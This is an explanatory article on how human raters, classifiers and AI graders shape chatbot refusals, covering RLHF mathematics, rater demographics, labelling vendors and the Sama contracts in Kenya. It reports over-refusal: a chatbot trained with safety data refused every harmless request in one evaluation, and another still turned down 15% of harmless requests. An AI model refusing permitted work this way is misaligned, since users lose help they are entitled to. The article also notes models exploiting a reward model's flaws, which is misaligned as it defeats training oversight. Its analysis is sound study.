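# The people who rate chatbot safety, and how their background affects what is judged inappropriate

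## How human judgements become a chatbot's safety behaviour

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Learning to predict words does not by itself make the model refuse any requests, so the companies that train these models, usually called labs, write rules about what a chatbot should refuse and pay people to apply them to examples. These people are usually called raters, though many sources call them labellers, annotators or data workers.

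Raters label text as harmful or harmless and choose between possible chatbot answers. Models then learn from these labels and choices. It is not obvious how much a rater's own views can influence this process, because what the rater believes, what the written guidelines require and what the trained model does can all differ.

### One borderline request

An over-refusal occurs when a chatbot mistakenly refuses a harmless request. For example, a teacher might ask for a short lesson that helps ten-year-olds recognise grooming, the way some adults win a child's trust in order to abuse the child, and tells them who to go to for help. The request is harmless and useful, but a badly tuned chatbot will refuse it because it mentions children and sexual behaviour together, as a harmful request would.

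Human judgement can affect the reply at five points, the first of which is before the model exists, when labs filter the training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, hash-matching (checking a file's digital fingerprint against those of known illegal files) and model-based classifiers among the ways to screen out unlawful material. People choose the keywords, and classifiers commonly learn from texts that people have labelled. A crude rule could remove child-protection leaflets along with abusive material, and a model trained without such leaflets would probably write a worse lesson.

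Raters then write example answers, such as the lesson the chatbot should have produced, and the model learns to imitate them. In a preference comparison, the rater instead sees several answers to the same request, perhaps a good lesson, the same lesson with too many warnings, and a flat refusal, and says which is best.

A safety classifier is a separate model that detects harmful text. A lab can run it on the teacher's request or on the chatbot's reply and block whatever it flags, even if the chatbot wrote a good lesson.

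The last point is testing before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety report on a model released that September. The company ran its main safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, so that the scores describe the model itself. It measured both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Someone has to decide that the grooming lesson belongs among the harmless requests. Once they do, a refusal counts as an error, and the developers can adjust the training.

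OpenAI describes its overall approach as layered, combining refusals the model has learned, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of misuse. A teacher looking at a refusal would struggle to tell which layer produced it.

### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns preference comparisons into behaviour. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Labs have since changed much of the method. But according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference comparisons remain one of the two dominant training signals where answers can't be checked automatically, along with scoring against a written rubric.

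OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user types in), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, and the raters also wrote nearly nine in ten of these. The resulting model could follow instructions passably, and all the later steps built on it.

Next the raters compared answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking is an economical way to collect judgements, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs: six pairs for four answers, 36 for nine. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

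$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. D is the collection of comparisons, E is the average over D, and r_θ(x, y) is the reward, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, that pair contributes about 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the pair contributes about 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

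The difference between two answers' reward scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer the first to the second. Suppose 70 raters in 100 would choose the plain grooming lesson over the version full of warnings. The odds are 70 to 30, and the natural logarithm of 70/30 is about 0.85, so a reward model that fits these raters well will score the plain lesson about 0.85 higher. An even split gives a gap of zero. The preference of the 30 who liked the warnings only narrows the gap, because each answer gets a single score.

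OpenAI could rarely see disagreements between raters directly because, to save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons. The reward model therefore had to learn the raters' general tendency from single votes on many different prompts. Reward models of this kind correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters whose labels they were trained on, which is close to the rate at which those raters agreed with one another.

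In the reinforcement learning step no rater is present. The chatbot receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets a score from the reward model; an algorithm (PPO, for proximal policy optimization) then shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts here, without any human labels. What the chatbot maximises is not quite the raw reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

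The fraction compares the probability of answer y under the chatbot in training (RL) with its probability under the earlier model trained on example answers (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning). Averaged over answers, the subtracted term grows as the chatbot drifts from that earlier model. Without this penalty, a chatbot can learn to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates and that no rater would have liked. The InstructGPT models that OpenAI preferred were also trained on ordinary text prediction during this step, because RLHF alone had made the models worse at some standard language tasks.

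Each ranking a rater gives slightly adjusts a scoring function, called the reward model, which then scores answers nobody has ranked. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why their model hedged too much on simple questions. They had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, and they thought the reward model had learned to do the same. If they were right, the hedging came from the guidelines and not from the raters' temperament.

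### What InstructGPT's raters judged, and what reached the model

Before ranking the outputs, raters scored each one from 1 to 7 and filled in a set of yes-or-no boxes. One box was "inappropriate for customer assistant". Others covered sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, denigration of a protected class, expressing a moral judgement, and encouraging or failing to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm.

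Earlier in the project, raters judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this because it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. Raters who tick the replacement, "inappropriate for customer assistant", are judging whether the text fits an imagined job, and might not find the text immoral.

The boxes also had no direct effect on training, because the loss above uses only the order of the answers. A tick could affect the reward model only if the rater also ranked that answer lower. Ouyang and colleagues used the ticks to compare finished models. InstructGPT's answers were more often appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's, but most of the other problems were too rare to show a statistically significant difference.

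Raters did not have to rank inappropriate answers lower. When they were producing training data, OpenAI instructed them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order only for the final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Even then, outside high-stakes fields such as medicine or law, raters could prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly more harmful. They were to decide close calls by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

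InstructGPT usually did what the user told it to, even where this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI left refusals for later work, partly because it worried that a model might over-generalise and turn down innocent requests. InstructGPT is therefore a good example of how RLHF works, but a poor one of how chatbots came to refuse requests.

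*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that used raters' judgements to teach a chatbot to refuse. The raters knew the company's policies and had been labelling similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they collected four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. If the chatbot should refuse the request, a perfect refusal earned 7 and disallowed content earned 1. These judgements made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, yet after the first training run the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team concluded that the data had too few examples of refusals ranked low because the request was harmless.

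After repairs, the model produced no unsafe answers in a human evaluation, but it still complied with only 85% of harmless requests, against 98% for a version without the safety data. At least in the first run, the mix of training examples caused the excessive refusals, rather than squeamish raters.

Raters' own assumptions can still affect their judgements. In another of the team's experiments, some raters ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of how personal bias can influence rankings when instructions are incomplete.

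### A classifier label is a different judgement

News reports about the workers in Kenya who labelled harmful text for OpenAI often confuse labelling text for a safety classifier with making preference comparisons. The two jobs differ in what the worker sees and in what the resulting model can do.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. Raters read one piece of text at a time and record which categories of content it falls into. The classifier learns to predict these labels for eight categories, including sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, violence and self-harm. It gives a text a score for each category, but does not rank or write answers.

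A reward model's loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. This means a reward doesn't show whether an answer belongs to a category, as a classifier's output does. If all nine answers on a rater's screen are bad, one of them still ranks first, whereas a classifier can flag all nine. But the classifier can't assess whether a refusal was kind or whether the teacher's lesson was any good, because it was never given labels for those qualities.

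OpenAI's guidelines permit medical and sex-education material and place sexual content involving minors at the most severe level. The teacher's lesson on grooming belongs with the education material, but a classifier may rely on surface features. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were labelled undesired. If words about children and bodies appeared mostly in abusive training texts, a classifier could flag the lesson in the same way, even if no rater had thought it improper.

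Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so OpenAI used the current version of the classifier to pick out likely or doubtful cases for labelling. The better this selection works, the more harmful text raters have to read. In a random sample, 3.4% of texts received at least one undesired label, compared with about 40% of the texts the classifier selected. For sexual content involving minors, the share rose from 0.24% to 2.42%.

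A classifier can still influence the chatbot's behaviour indirectly. Labs can use one to filter training data, and Mu and colleagues used a moderation model to find the safety-related prompts for reinforcement learning. But a worker who marks a passage as abusive does not choose the chatbot's reply. Whether that label leads to a refusal also depends on other people's decisions about where to use the classifier and what score should trigger a block.

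AI graders, models that judge answers against written rules, now do some of the work in place of human raters. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used such grading in safety training since GPT-4, and acknowledges that the change can reduce human oversight. The researchers who developed the method labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as jobs for paid workers.

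## Who the raters are, and what the labs disclose about them

The most detailed figures on raters' nationality and age come from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between 2020 and 2022. The groups were small and the models they trained are several generations old, so the figures are out of date. The labs have since published less about their raters, and much of what outsiders know comes from journalists, unions and researchers. They can often identify the companies that hire raters, but seldom the people who rated a particular model.

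### OpenAI's early raters

The roughly 40 contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers were hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe each accounted for 5%. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

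The percentages make the survey look more precise than it is. They are consistent with 18 people answering the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. If two more Americans had answered, Americans would have been the largest group.

Still, this small survey shows that at least 15 of the raters were not American, so InstructGPT was not the product of American taste alone. It can't give the make-up of the whole team, because the nationality of about 22 raters is unknown. Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% of the team, if none of those 22 was Filipino, to 65%, if all of them were. The usual margin of error doesn't apply, because it assumes a random sample and these raters chose whether to reply.

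The survey also can't show whose judgements counted most. The replies were anonymous, so nobody can match them to rankings, and raters may do very unequal amounts of work. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI used 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, another data vendor. Five of these 56 people supplied about half the data. If the work on InstructGPT was nearly as uneven, a few raters who never answered the survey could have had more influence than everyone who did.

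The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not religion, politics, parenthood or any experience of abuse. Readers therefore can't tell from them how much these raters knew about child exploitation. Even the ethnicity figures are hard to interpret, because ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian" although only four were Filipino. The published list has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents may have picked the nearest label.

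OpenAI's raters on an earlier project had a different makeup. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI recruited these raters through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was Bangladeshi. Women made up 62%, compared with 44% in the InstructGPT survey. Both surveys are too small for much of a comparison, but they suggest that one lab's raters can differ considerably between projects.

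Neither team presented its raters as representative of people in general. Stiennon and colleagues argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, particularly on tasks where people disagree about what it should do. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to "human values" more broadly. They also said the law prevented them from hiring contractors based on demographics.

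### Anthropic's and Google's early raters

Anthropic relied much more on Americans. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, and the other half were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a typical week the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, because they chose to do more and because payment per task encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. The payment method therefore influenced whose preferences the model learned.

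Anthropic used a larger group for red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports on 324 US-based workers, 307 of them from MTurk. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. Only 115 answered the demographic survey, and 79% of them identified as white, slightly above the 75.8% in the US census estimate. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected the kind of attack they tried. They checked whether the most prolific workers had skewed the main results about the models and found no significant effect, but this check is little help in understanding what different people consider harmful.

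*LaMDA* (2022) reports that 116 people labelled the safety of answers from LaMDA, a Google chatbot model that preceded Gemini. Google acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among them and that the pool might not reflect the model's users. *STAR* (2024), a study of red teaming, asked its participants about disability and religion as well as age, gender and ethnicity. Just over half of them were under 35, and for logistical reasons the study included only people living in the United States.

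Across these projects the raters were mostly young adults, but their nationalities varied. Anyone making a general claim about "the people who trained chatbots" has to specify the lab, year and task.

### The companies between the labs and the raters

Labs rarely employ raters directly. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit elsewhere. Silva compiled the list from publicly available media reports, union statements and company publications, and says it is probably incomplete. It does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

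Some of the intermediaries are outsourcing firms. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a woman who worked night shifts in Nairobi for one of them, Sama, a San Francisco company that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. Sama employed her, but she did the work in Meta's software, and Meta's system tracked her productivity.

Outlier, a task platform owned by Scale AI, signs people up as independent contractors and pays them per task. They need not share an office, a manager or even a country. Other vendors, such as Surge AI, supply a lab with a pool of raters for a project, as with WebGPT. These types overlap. Silva classes Scale AI as a platform, but some of the InstructGPT raters recruited through it had close contact with OpenAI's researchers.

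Arends reports that contracts can also pass through other companies in between, including subsidiaries in India or the Philippines and shell companies in tax havens. Developers can also buy rating work along with computing power. Amazon's cloud service offers access to what it describes as over 500,000 contractors on MTurk, or to vendors that Amazon has screened for security. Developers can buy ratings this way without knowing anything about the raters.

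The contracts can also end abruptly. In 2024 Google ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Appen, whose workers had been training the model that became Gemini, and said the work would go to "new suppliers". In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google then stopped working with Scale too. In April 2026 Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract there.

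A lab that changes vendors can replace most of a model's raters even when the guidelines stay the same. The new raters may be older or younger, or live on another continent, and a survey of the old ones no longer applies. If a chatbot became stricter in the following months, an outsider could not easily tell whether the cause was the new raters, new guidelines or another part of the training.

### Where raters work

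There is no reliable count of chatbot raters by country. The evidence comes from local studies and individual cases, many of them about other kinds of data work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes the continent's content moderation industry, in which intermediary companies employ people for tasks such as filtering hate speech and classifying text, images and video. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports on contract workers in Ghana who moderate violent and sexual material. In Colombia, AFP (2025) spoke to Oskarina Fuentes, who works from her home in Medellín for five labelling platforms.

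| Country | Documented work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Training Meta's AI systems, including its smart glasses, for Sama | Arends |
| Ghana | Moderating violent and sexual material on contract | Brookings |
| Philippines | Labelling data for Google's self-driving car division, for Scale AI | Silva |
| Ireland | AI training and other services for Meta, for Covalen | Silva |
| United States | Improving Google's Gemini and AI search features, for GlobalLogic | Silva |
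| Colombia | Tasks for five labelling platforms, from home | AFP |

The size of a country's data-work industry is a poor guide to how much its people shape chatbots, because some of that work, such as marking pedestrians for self-driving cars, has no effect on what a chatbot refuses. Social media moderators judge whether material is acceptable, but their decisions affect a chatbot only if a lab trains on them. The Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI through Sama are a better-documented example of data workers shaping chatbots.

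Location is also a weak clue to background. Fuentes is a Venezuelan working in Colombia, so a list of raters by country would put her under Colombia and leave out where she comes from. People in richer countries do this work too. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and its research partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They did the study because researchers knew less about American data workers than about those in the Global South.

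### Raters with professional training

Since 2023, labs have increasingly looked for raters who know a particular field. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that intermediaries in the United States recruit doctors, lawyers, scientists and people with PhDs to test models' reasoning, score their answers and label difficult cases. They work on gig contracts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, about to begin a PhD in literature, who saw an online advertisement in December 2024 for work training language models. OpenAI says it worked with "experienced professionals" on data for GPT-6 Astra so that the model could help with the kind of work they do.

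Among earlier raters, nearly all the InstructGPT respondents and most of the WebGPT contractors had degrees. More recently, labs have sought raters with expertise in a specific subject. A doctor can notice that a confident answer recommends the wrong dose, an error that a literature graduate would probably miss.

It is less clear how far this change affects decisions about inappropriate content. OpenAI mentions its professionals in connection with knowledge work, not refusals. A lawyer who corrects a draft contract may never see a borderline request about children. Expertise also answers only part of the question such a request raises. A child-protection worker could tell whether the teacher's lesson on grooming describes the right warning signs. The worker would also have an informed opinion on whether a chatbot should give that lesson to an unverified user, but no special authority, because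 that is a question of policy.

Specialists in the same field can also disagree sharply. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had experts use a rubric set in advance to score how much the model would help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Two of the chemists rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. Another found it a very weak assistant and gave it zero. These experts were testing a finished model's dangerous abilities, not supplying training preferences, but their disagreement suggests that qualified raters won't always reach the same answer, even with a rubric.

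### Who sets the standard when a model grades

In 2022 Anthropic introduced a form of AI grading called Constitutional AI. According to *Claude models explained*, by the data vendor Toloka, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which answers fit the principles better, and its preferences become training data for reinforcement learning. People still write the principles, but they no longer make all the comparisons. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026 and says the principles help generate conversations, answers and preference rankings.

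OpenAI moved from the rule-based rewards of the GPT-4 period to what it calls deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about how they apply to a request before answering. OpenAI similarly says that reasoning allows GPT-6 Astra to follow the "specific guidelines and model policies" the company has set. Google combines models and people. It told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, that it uses methods "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI" along with people who revise answers. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces Google's replies.

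Suppose a lab's staff write a rule permitting age-appropriate material that helps children recognise abuse. The AI grader receives the teacher's request for a lesson on grooming, a possible answer and the rule. It gives the plain lesson a high score and the flat refusal a low one, and training moves the chatbot towards the lesson. No rater has judged this request. The people who wrote the rule decided the outcome, together with the researchers who checked the grader against a sample of human-labelled answers.

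Now suppose the rule forbids sexual content involving minors but doesn't mention education. The grader has to classify the lesson based on its own training, which may include the judgements of earlier raters. Ten human raters given the same rule might split six to four. A single grader will tend to reach the same result each time, so if it is wrong, it can repeat the mistake across thousands of training examples. Using an AI grader therefore shifts some influence from the raters' backgrounds to the assumptions of the staff who write the rules.

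OpenAI's rules for teenage users are a current example of a standard set by staff. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains principles for users under 18. OpenAI turns these into age-specific rules in its safety policies, with stricter limits on sexual content than for adults, and trains and tests the model against them. The company also cautions that safety scores from different system cards are not directly comparable, partly because its policies and graders change over time. A chatbot's scores can therefore rise or fall because OpenAI has changed what it counts as a violation.

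### What the labs say about their raters today

Anthropic includes a short section on raters in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It lists the same three jobs as in the Opus 5 card, says it finds the workers through "data work platforms", and sets out a policy on fair pay and safe workplaces. It does not use the section to name the platforms or to disclose how many workers there are or which countries they work in. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives more detail about people who tested the model's abilities in biology. For example, it reports that 57 people from the top of the US labour market in machine learning for biology supplied the human scores for one benchmark.

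OpenAI's descriptions of its training data have become vaguer. In December 2025 it still listed information from "human trainers" among the training data for GPT-5.2. The corresponding section for GPT-6 Astra, published nine months later, does not mention them. OpenAI's training summary for the European Union says that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for its models, which suggests that people still do this work, but it doesn't identify the vendors or say how many people they hired.

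The form that companies fill in for these European summaries has no question about who labelled the data. It covers public datasets, web crawlers, user data and synthetic data, and has a box for other sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions "preference data" without saying whose preferences. Some of the people who influence Claude are not paid raters. Anthropic says that it may train on conversations in which users have clicked a feedback button, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

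Google likewise lists human-preference data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, but does not describe the people who provided it. NVIDIA's listing for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, gives the training data's labelling method as "Undisclosed".

Stanford CRFM gave Google zero on all three of its indicators about human-made data, which cover where the data come from, what instructions the workers receive, and how and where they work. The third requires a company to state the workers' pay and protections and name any country where at least a quarter of them are located. Google answered with its general principles for sourcing data work. It withheld the sources, arguing that details of the training data could help people compromise AI systems. Attackers could study detailed guidelines for loopholes,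 but it is harder to see how they would benefit from knowing which countries the raters live in.

In 2025 Meta refused to disclose which annotation services it had used to develop its models, as did Amazon and Google, according to Silva. Workers and reporters have since revealed some of this information. Covalen's staff in Dublin made their work for Meta public by going on strike in January 2026, and Sama's role in Nairobi drew attention again when the company announced the April redundancies.

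## What workers in Kenya did for ChatGPT

In 2021 OpenAI wanted many more customers to use its language models, which could produce racist, violent or sexually abusive text. It needed labelled examples to train a tool to detect such text, so it hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, to supply the labels.

Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from Perrigo (2023), whose investigation for TIME magazine drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including workers' payslips. Perrigo also interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

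### The contracts and the work

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, covering written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers split into three teams, one for each subject. From November, OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of passages, most between about 100 and 1,000 words long. Later reports give a higher number of workers, about 50 in the Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) and 51 in the Guardian article *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023).

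Workers read one passage at a time and gave it a category, and sometimes a subcategory. Richard Mathenge, who led a team, listed some of the labels in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*: child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content. These labels closely resemble the sexual-content categories of OpenAI's moderation classifier. One of the classifier's categories covers acts that could be illegal, and Markov and colleagues defined illegality mostly by US law. If Mathenge's team used the same definitions, a worker in Nairobi who labeled a passage illegal was applying an American legal standard, whatever they thought of the passage.

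At first the workers did not know that the client was OpenAI, and they did not know where the passages came from. Some came from the internet. OpenAI had prompted its own models to write others, because real examples of some kinds of harmful text were scarce.

### Disputed pay, workload and counselling

Sama and the workers disagree about most of the conditions. These are the versions that Perrigo published:

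| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| OpenAI's rate of $12.50 an hour | Six to nine times what workers took home | Also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions on offer | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

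The pay ranges overlap, and they may differ partly because they cover different workers. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior labellers. They earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of around $70 for the explicit nature of the work, and commission for speed and accuracy, which came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

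Mathenge gave TheWrap a lower figure of about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. He may have left out the bonus, since the basic salary alone works out at about 87 cents an hour for five nine-hour shifts a week. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama's lowest figure is slightly below that, but it is after tax, and a minimum wage normally applies to pay before tax.

By Sama's figures, workers received between 12% and 30% of the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known their share was so small. It also said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets.

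Accounts of the workload differ. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst, told Rowe that he viewed up to 700 passages a day. Mathenge gave a figure of 250 to 350 pages a day in an interview with Wangari for *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (2024). An analyst checking other people's labels might get through more passages than an agent assigning them. According to The Wall Street Journal, the passages also grew longer, from no more than two sentences at first to five or six paragraphs later.

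The contract payments give a rough estimate of how many passages the workers labelled. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in total, less than the $200,000 originally agreed, because the work ended early. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. The workers would have labelled roughly 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at 150 to 250 a shift.

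Perrigo's "tens of thousands" of passages therefore fits Sama's figure better. But the workers could still be right if several people read each passage, or if 150 to 250 was a target they often missed. The published numbers also don't fit together very well. The project lasted about five months, but 1,330 shifts divided among three dozen people is only about 37 each, less than two months of full-time work.

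OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse tasks without penalty. But one worker told Perrigo that Sama's managers had repeatedly denied requests for individual sessions.

Markov and colleagues make the stronger claim that counsellors vetted all of OpenAI's annotators and that the annotators knew the risks before they agreed to take part. But the former Sama workers told Rowe that nobody had adequately warned them. Markov and colleagues refer only to "data vendors", so they may have meant another company, or they may have been repeating inaccurate assurances from Sama.

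### Whether Kenyans "did the RLHF"

Many accounts of the project say that Kenyan workers did the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for ChatGPT. TheWrap, for instance, describes Mathenge's team sorting explicit passages into categories and presents this as an example of RLHF.

The Sama workers appear to have labelled material for a safety classifier. Neither the reported contract terms nor the workers' accounts mention comparing chatbot answers. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. It said their work had also helped to remove toxic material from training data.

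None of the InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality in OpenAI's survey was Kenyan. Some of those who did not reply may have been, but neither OpenAI nor the journalists who investigated the project have connected Sama to the InstructGPT rankings.

OpenAI's wording may have added to the confusion. In 2023 it described data annotation in Kenya and elsewhere as one of its ways of collecting "human feedback", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. A label on a passage is human feedback in the ordinary sense, but not in the sense used in RLHF.

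The Sama workers therefore did not help decide which of two replies ChatGPT should give, but labels like theirs made the filter much better. Markov and colleagues tested a classifier trained on public and artificial examples, then added about 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's customer traffic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for detecting sexual content involving minors rose from 0.78 to 0.91, and its score for self-harm rose from 0.09 to 0.62. It is unclear how many of these samples, if any, Sama workers labelled.

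Only about 5% of the classifier's training samples were in languages other than English. Karen Hao, who reported The Wall Street Journal's podcast, said in 2023 that more harmful text could get through when people used ChatGPT in Swahili. Workers in Nairobi may therefore have helped build a filter that protected people less when they wrote in Swahili, Kenya's national language.

The evidence that Kenyans did RLHF work is better for other projects. Hao, interviewed about her book in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, separates the workers who built OpenAI's filter from those who taught models what a good answer looks like. Winnie, one of the second group, worked for Remotasks, Scale AI's task platform. She would wait months for a task and then work for 22 hours straight to earn as much as she could.

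Remotasks had workers in Kenya. HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta & Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026) repeats a complaint from The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group, that the platform disabled Kenyan accounts without notice and left many workers without wages they had earned. But Winnie never knew which company she was working for, so her testimony can't show that Kenyans ranked answers for ChatGPT.

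### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law, for a separate OpenAI pilot project that was apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, told Perrigo that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, but did not say exactly what the images were for.

Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and charged $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some of the images were in category "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse material. Others showed different kinds of sexual violence, or death and serious injury.

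The companies disagree about how this happened. Sama said its original agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama's staff in East Africa objected, and the company stopped the pilot. Sama also said that the employees who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper checks, and that it had dismissed some people as a result.

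OpenAI said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images and did not need them for its filters. It also said that when Sama reported trying to collect such images, OpenAI immediately replied that there had been a miscommunication.

OpenAI's two statements to Perrigo are hard to reconcile. In the first, OpenAI confirmed that the 1,400 images included C4 material. In the second, it said it had not opened the images and so could not confirm whether any belonged in that category. Perhaps the first statement only repeated the labels on Sama's delivery.

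The additional instructions would probably settle the matter, but neither company appears to have published them. If they listed all of OpenAI's categories without saying which ones to leave out, both accounts could be mostly true. Sama's staff could have read the list as a request, even if OpenAI meant it only as a guide to sorting images.

### Why the contracts ended early

The text contracts were meant to run for about a year. Sama told the workers in late February 2022 that the project was ending. Some labelling continued, and in early March a worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an ambiguous story. Sama delivered the last labels that month, eight months early.

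Sama has given several reasons for pulling out. It told Perrigo that the image pilot had led it to cancel all its work for OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal similarly heard of a dispute over a related project. Sama told Rowe it wanted to concentrate on computer vision, which means labelling images and video. Workers remember managers saying the company did not want to expose them to such material again.

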